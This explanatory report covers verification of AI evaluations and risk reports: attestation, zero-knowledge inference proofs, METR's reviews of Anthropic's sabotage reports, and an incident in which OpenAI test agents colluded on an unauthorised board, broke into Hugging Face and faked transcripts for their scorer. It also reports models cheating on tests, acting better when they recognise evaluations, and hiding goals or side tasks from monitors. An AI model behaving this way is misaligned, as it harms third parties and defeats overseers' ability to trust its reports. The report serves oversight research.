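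1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test, and each calculates its hash.
2. The chip loads the program into memory that even the computer's owner can't read. It hashes the program and signs the hash with a private key from the manufacturer.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash. The developer then sends in its weights and the auditor sends in the questions, encrypted so that only this program can read them.
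4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

The signed hash is called a hardware attestation, and the protected memory is called an enclave. Tinfoil (2026), which sells this kind of computing, calls the arrangement a "verifiable clean room". The company worked on one with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, who wanted to evaluate the weights of leading models without taking possession of them. Developers also have reasons to want such hardware. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the security company Pattern Labs have described servers that can read encrypted data only after they have been verified as trustworthy, partly to protect model weights from theft.

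A hardware attestation identifies the program that ran the test, but the developer could have loaded a different model from the one it sells. The program should therefore also release a hash of the model's weights, which outsiders can compare with a hash of the model in service. They can trust the second hash only if the model in service also runs on attested hardware.

Both sides must also trust the chip. Song objects that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. He adds that it requires everyone to use particular chips with confidential-computing features, which excludes others such as Google's TPUs.

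The two sides can also agree to release too little. If only the score leaves the enclave, the auditor won't find out if the model cheated, as Sol did. An auditor could study the transcripts if they were released too, but the developer may worry about what they reveal. Even then, the public can't judge the questions, because an evaluator who hides its test from developers also hides it from everyone else. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* is largely about this problem.

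### FlashProve and its rivals

A developer that doesn't want to rely on a chip manufacturer could use zero-knowledge proofs. The developer commits to the model's weights once, then provides each answer with a proof that the committed model produced it.

Such proofs long worked only for small models. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved the output of GPT-2-sized models in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor, according to Solberg. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, a system the company's researchers built with collaborators including cryptographers at EPFL and MIT. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only part of its network, about 17 billion parameters, for each token.

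FlashProve first replaces the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers, so that the same question always gives the same answer. The developer then commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and must be repeated after roughly 16 million requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each 1,024-token request. Checking a proof takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Most of the computation goes into making the proofs, which took about 70 to 95 times as much chip time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running models.

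Proving every reply in a busy service would be a heavy burden, but a developer has to prove a benchmark score only once. For a multiple-choice test of 500 questions, each short enough to fit in 1,024 tokens, one chip working at 110 tokens per second could prove all the answers in about 80 minutes. A reviewer could check them on one processor thread in about three hours. By default, FlashProve checks only one token per request, the one the model rates most likely to come next. That could be enough for a multiple-choice question, because the answer can be one letter.

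FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is too low for the tests that matter most for safety. A model that spends hours on one of METR's coding tasks, for example, reads and writes far more than that. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that the system also requires a mixture-of-experts model and hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Someone who timed the proofs might learn something about the weights too, a risk that Anthropic left for later work.

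Solberg, who built a rival system called Sable, adds that FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling most chatbots use to choose their words. Solberg also says that if the provider cuts a reply short, it passes as a shorter reply. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers also tried checking every token in a reply and saw no measurable loss of speed. Solberg says this option uses a looser rule than requiring the most likely token each time.

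#### The model in the proof and the model in service

The proof covers the whole-number version of the model, but companies normally serve a different version. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from an ordinary version with the whole-number version's preferred tokens, and Ticong reports that no reply matched at every position.

Solberg cites FlashProve's figures, which show that the two versions preferred different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one collection of text and 9.4% in another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of disagreement, all the tokens in a 100-token reply would match about once in 1,100 times. An honest company would therefore fail the strict check almost every time unless it served the whole-number model.

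Whether customers would accept a whole-number version of a model depends on how well it performs. Solberg tested Sable's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models, and they scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge. The score may therefore barely change, even though the wording of the answers often does. He notes that FlashProve ran no such benchmark.

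Song, an independent researcher with no part in Anthropic's project, tries to prove ordinary replies directly. The provider records its normal calculations, commits to the record, and proves that a random sample of steps is correct within the rounding error that honest hardware produces. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k random checks miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k

With σ at 0.5 and k at 105, a cheating provider has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of passing every check in a single draw. That many checks would be excessive if an inspector picked the sample at random. But here the provider calculates the sample from a hash of its own commitment, so it can privately make small changes to the commitment and redraw until it gets a sample it can pass. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves the provider a chance of about 1 in 2⁴¹.

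At Song's default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass the check. That might be acceptable for catching a company that sends customers to a cheap model, but it is far too loose for a multiple-choice test, where changing one token changes the answer. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and Song estimates that proving would then take about 6.6 times as much work.

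| System | Model tested | Reported speed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second | 1,024 tokens; whole-number model; no sampling |
| VerInf | The same | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Speed |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | Not zero-knowledge, so it suits models with public weights |
| Attestable | A different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second | Code not published; 16,000 tokens |
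| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | Checks a sample; tolerates some cheating |

Infobae takes the figures for VerInf and Attestable from Anthropic's report. Attestable's token limit comes from noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which describes the company's results as an early test on a single H100. The systems ran on different chips and prove different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable.

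Anyone who relies on these proofs also relies on the software that checks them. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, to prove that its protocol is secure. It wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. The program that makes the proofs had no formal checking. A bug in that program couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

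### Valid proofs of misleading scores

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving which version of a model is running looks achievable with current methods. An auditor could then confirm that the model in service is the one outsiders evaluated. Otherwise, a company could swap the model after publishing its score, and the score would mean little. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial products, according to Ticong.

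A proof would not have helped resolve the disputes over Sol and Astra. OpenAI could have proved every move Astra made in both harnesses, and readers would still have had to decide which score to use. A proof of Sol's coding answers would have confirmed that Sol wrote them, including the ones it got by cheating. To judge what a test measures, reviewers have to read the tasks and the transcripts.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. The same weights could produce careful answers in the test and careless ones in ordinary use, with a valid proof each time. METR worries that future models with few visible faults may have learned to avoid detection. It says checking for this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which pre-release evaluators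 don't normally have.

A proof also doesn't show how many other runs there were. If a developer runs the 200-question test 20 times and publishes the highest score, that score will be about six points too high on average, and every answer behind it will have a valid proof. Sable makes this harder by taking its random seed partly from a number the customer supplies, so the developer can't keep drawing seeds until it gets a lucky one. The developer could still try 20 differently worded prompts. A public register of planned tests, like those for clinical trials, would help only if the developer entered every test. When an outside organisation runs the test, as Chatbot Arena did, it has its own record of every version a company submitted and can publish the full list.

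## What can outside reviewers establish from an AI developer's risk reports and incident logs?

A developer that says its model is safe to use bases that claim on test scores, what it knows about the model's training, what its staff have seen the model do, and how well its monitoring would catch bad behaviour. Some developers combine this evidence in a risk report, a written argument that the chance of a catastrophe is low. Much of the evidence is confidential, so they publish a redacted version.

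In a document review, an outside group reads the unredacted report, asks for more evidence and publishes an opinion on its argument. METR, the nonprofit that measured Sol's time horizon, reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments this way between October 2025 and May 2026.

### The pilot review

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered one risk, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successor's training data. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

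Anthropic sent METR its draft risk report on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the full text, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. They compared the full text with the public version and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction, so readers could at least see where text had been removed.

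METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that Anthropic had not penalised the model for bad intentions in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Monitors check this reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down.

Anthropic first said that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question led Anthropic to correct an important factual error, but Anthropic found the error in its own records and reported it against its own interest. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR might have had no way of knowing that it was wrong.

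To guard against false answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses. Anthropic called for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies. Suppose that one in ten of the relevant employees knew an answer was false and would say so. One randomly chosen interviewee would have a 10% chance of exposing it, and ten would have a 65% chance. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which takes less effort than interviews because many people could then notice a false answer.

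Anthropic estimated how much more computing, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. This estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability, but METR could not verify it directly and had to trust Anthropic. According to METR, the only redacted material that affected its assessment was this estimate and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers could not see the estimate, so they had to rely on METR's account of it.

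The main dispute was about hidden reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 could have learned to conceal simple bad aims without reasoning about concealment, and that clean chains of thought were therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company's team said that it largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern.

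METR said the pilot's practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the facts it was given, but it relied on the company's honesty and care for many of those facts.

### Private answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic shared its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that the reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and asked for more information on over two dozen points. They agreed with all five redactions, though they thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them.

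Some of Anthropic's private answers changed METR's review. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, but that a basic human check suggested these were no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

Anthropic had also reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. This was a sensible response to a correction that favoured Anthropic, since whatever let one mistake through may have let others through.

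The reviewers could catch one problem from public documents alone. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's job rested mainly on a staff survey. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But another Anthropic document shows that three had first called this likely and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

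The survey would have been weak evidence even if all 16 respondents had initially said no. If Anthropic had chosen them at random, up to 17% of its staff could still have believed the opposite, at the 95% confidence level. Five of the 16 initially gave the opposite answer, which puts the estimate at 31%. A survey also measures only what staff believe about a model, and they could all be wrong.

METR also had its own evidence from measuring time horizons, where it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Still, because of these and other lapses, METR thought Anthropic's tests could have missed similar behaviour. It also thought Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial tests and behave better in them. It therefore rated itself "uncertain" about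 Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from those tests.

METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not control this evidence, but it arrived too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model.

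Anthropic revised its report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions of the report and told readers to rely on its review of the original. This was good practice, because a developer can remove an objection either by supplying better evidence or by deleting a weak argument.

The pilot terms allowed Anthropic to veto the entire review, but it did not. METR did reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared.

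### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR's third review, published in May 2026, was its most critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about models that could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field was very low. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion.

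Anthropic had again used a staff survey. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, offered answer options that were too coarse, and was poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic's argument was about full automation and did not cover the possibility that a model could be dangerous earlier, by greatly speeding up AI research that people still directed.

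METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The inadequacy of the report's evidence was the most useful finding, and a reader who saw only that METR "agreed" would have missed it. The Copenhagen commission also separated the question of whether Cook's claim was true from whether his records supported it.

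METR also wrote a second version of this review, *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026), to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR still criticised the survey and thought that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation. Anthropic's argument stopped at Opus 4.6, so neither version of the review, however sound, applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

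Not every risk report gets an outside review. The blogger Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested one for the August 2026 report but had not done so.

### Four companies and a silent exit

A reviewer who responds to a developer's report starts from the risks and evidence the developer chose to include. METR instead wrote its own assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR could therefore test the models, but it relied on the companies for much of what it learned about their safeguards.

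METR asked whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks step by step using software tools, could start a "rogue deployment". It defined this as a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

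The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits this judgement was subjective. Each company could also withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information, which would have been harder for Anthropic to do in the Opus 4.6 review. Readers of METR's report therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left because it disliked the findings, or whether METR never invited one.

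The right to leave could also have influenced METR even if every company stayed. METR says it depends on good working relationships with developers, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

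METR stands by its conclusions. The main one, that the companies' own agents could plausibly go rogue, is hard to explain as an attempt to please them, since no company would want to hear it. The report's omissions are a better reason for doubt. A customer or regulator would learn little from it about which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, and METR partly intended this.

### Reading the logs of the Hugging Face incident

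In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

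Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and used a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited them back twice, partly because they had written in their drafts that the data were incomplete.

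| Visit | Transcripts available | How complete they were |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% of relevant activity, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% of activity on the message board |

To measure how complete the transcripts were, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to an agent, but couldn't trace the last one. With one failure in 100, agents missing from the transcripts could still have written up to about 5% of the messages. The test also couldn't detect messages that agents had exchanged elsewhere, though the investigators' other searches suggested that these were a small minority.

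Incident logs have an advantage over risk reports because software records them automatically and nobody writes them to persuade a reviewer. But some of these agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and had experimented with faking parts of them. On the third visit, Wijk and colleagues found successful fakes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious trials. The investigators searched for subtler fakes and found none, but could not rule them out. They also saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts, but relied on its assurance that it had not.

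Three people could not read all this material. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at two million tokens each, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

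Wijk and colleagues caught several errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the attackers seem more innocent than they were. Sol was one of the two models behind the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. Using another developer's model, run on OpenAI's premises, would have reduced this conflict of interest.

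The other 95% were instances of an internal research model, which OpenAI said it had since deactivated and encrypted. The investigators could not query it, so they could not present it with the same situations again.

OpenAI also chose the dates the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and colleagues were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. They also left out earlier incidents in training and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. METR had called for investigations that would also trace such behaviour to its causes in training and test whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a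 full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI could redact confidential information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, though the investigators' private report contained over 100. The investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues say they stand by their findings, but that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

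OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August. The three investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit, so their report is not confirmation of OpenAI's account.

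## What did METR establish inside Anthropic, and what could readers check?

After its first reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR set out to use the company's internal data to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November.

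The answer matters because faster research can lead to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which each new model helps build a better one even sooner. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out that each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently it trained them, figures on computing power and headcount, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees, which covered a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive and withheld it altogether.

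METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who it believed were the company's best-informed researchers on measuring this kind of acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. Their help probably let METR understand the data much better than it could have from files alone, but they worked for the company METR was assessing.

Anthropic did not pay for METR's work. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations, but accepts free access and tokens from AI companies. In August METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, though it still depends on access. Zvi adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial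 acceleration, so its prior beliefs don't easily explain the result.

### How test scores become a rate of progress

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into a single score.

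The index relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a simple version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores together. On an invented scale with a at 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 would score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, and a model with an ability of 160 would score 73%. Analysts can then compare an old model with a new one that took harder tests, as long as enough models in between took both kinds.

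The estimate compares how fast ability rose before and after October 2025. If it rose by 10 points a year before, it rose by about 19 a year afterwards. But nobody can show that going from 160 to 170 on the index takes as much research as going from 130 to 140, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how the index spaces its points.

Anthropic supplied the scores, including those for three unreleased models that METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models have a large effect on the result. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in the technical document it published with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi concedes that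 someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change of pace.

In April Anthropic said, in a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, that anyone can reproduce the index's method from public scores, but that its internal version gives different numbers because it includes private benchmarks. Outsiders can therefore place the released models on a similar scale, but they can't query Model 4.

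METR also relied on Anthropic to say which models existed. If the company had trained a disappointing model in September and left it off the list, the line would look steeper than it should. There is no sign that this happened, and Anthropic had mixed incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like fast progress, but it had also promised stricter precautions once its progress doubled, which gave it a reason to prefer a lower figure.

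METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks, and certain models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure of around two. This makes it unlikely that one arbitrary choice by METR produced the result. But repeating the analysis can't reveal an error that affects all the scores, just as Mitchell and Duvall's two methods could not reveal whether Peary had invented his readings.

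METR's overall judgement is less precise than its interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Its team members disagreed, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

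The opening of METR's report, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, gives reasons to doubt the estimated acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace was 12 points a year rather than Anthropic's 10, then 19 points a year is a 1.6-fold acceleration, not 1.9-fold.

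However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and it thought the index had sometimes understated real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where METR found that test scores had not started rising much faster, even though AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Other readings of the same scores

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but interprets the trend differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In the invented example above, if 5 of the 19 points came from that jump, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. Rodriguez gives 1.4 as Ord's own figure.

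METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That doesn't quite answer Ord, because a company can increase its total computing power at a steady rate and still put an unusual share of it into one model. Whether to count the jump also depends on what the estimate is for. A government forecasting how capable next year's models will be should leave the jump out unless Anthropic can repeat it.

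Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the test scores. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This may well be right, but it doesn't help a reader choose between 1.4 and 1.9, because the reader can see only the test scores, and Ord has offered another explanation for them.

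Some sceptics compare Anthropic with other companies instead of with its own past. The writer Ramez Naam converted the Mythos result to Epoch's public index and argued that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead, while the field as a whole had not accelerated. If so, Anthropic may have caught up partly by learning from its rivals, which would not have required much help from its own AI. Zvi answers that Claude models have always done badly on this index for the same reasons, so one that stops doing badly is a break from the Claude trend. METR accepts that catching up could be part of the explanation.

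Anyone can partly test this objection, because other companies' scores are public. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, did so expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but Rodriguez reports that he ended up convinced. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped read OpenAI's incident logs, also changed his mind. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong.

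In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the more general objection that benchmarks are a poor guide to research, because tests that a computer can mark favour tidy tasks over messy real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. He hardly uses Anthropic's data, because Anthropic had not released any of comparable detail and quality. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a doubling on the index means a doubling in useful research, but it comes from other companies.

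### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR is more confident that Anthropic sped up than it is about the cause. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current gain. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, then without AI it would move at about 1.2 times its old pace.

METR reached this view partly by ruling out other causes, beginning with computing power. Rodriguez reports that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. This reasoning could fail if METR overlooked a cause, or if several small causes together sustained the acceleration when none could have done so alone.

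The timing also offers weak support. The line steepens around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours, but METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind Mythos and was confident that the advances it could identify came from human research. It conceded that this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". If METR and Anthropic are both right, AI became the main cause only during 2026.

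Staff described large productivity gains from using Claude. One told METR that colleagues find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose AI speeds up 55 days of a 100-day project twelvefold, while the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The project then takes about 50 days, so the pace only doubles, which happens to match METR's estimate.

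Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a related point about a smaller claim from April. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely.

Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. To lead a task, Claude must be able to complete most of it from a general instruction, under human oversight. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The increase shows that Claude's role grew quickly, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the research was finished.

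Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than working on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Because AI mostly assists people, METR had to estimate how quickly the same people would have worked without it, which makes the 80% harder to check.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR writes that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

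| Evidence | Who produced it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's scores | The estimate and its interval |
| Scores for Models 2, 3 and 4 | Anthropic | Points on a chart; nobody outside can repeat the tests |
| Growth in training compute | Anthropic's figures, METR's reading | METR's conclusion |
| AI's share of the gain, about 80% | METR's judgement | The share, with most of the reasoning redacted |
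| Productivity gain of 12 times | Staff, about themselves | The average, with METR's warning |
| Obstacles to further progress | Anthropic's data, METR's judgement | The conclusion, without the analysis |

Much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Readers who can't see it can't weigh it against other evidence or reach a different conclusion. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

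Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He argued that this would increase the risks that worry METR. He called it a trade-off Anthropic was still assessing. He also said that METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised to admit.

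McCandlish's reason for the redactions is more plausible than most excuses for secrecy, because Anthropic showed METR the records and let it publish an unwelcome conclusion. A company that wanted to hide the acceleration itself would probably not have done that. But the reason fits some redactions better than others. Details of which methods worked would clearly help a rival, while the overall size of the gain would help much less. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how far METR could give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Those estimates might have shown rivals which areas of research had sped up most, but readers can't tell whether they would have.

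Other experts could check METR's conclusion without the evidence being published. Zvi proposes that Congress obtain the full report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then ask those experts to read the hidden evidence in confidence.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic had published its own account of the acceleration on 14 August, two days after METR's work began. This was its second risk report and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models did so well that the tests could no longer measure their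 capabilities.

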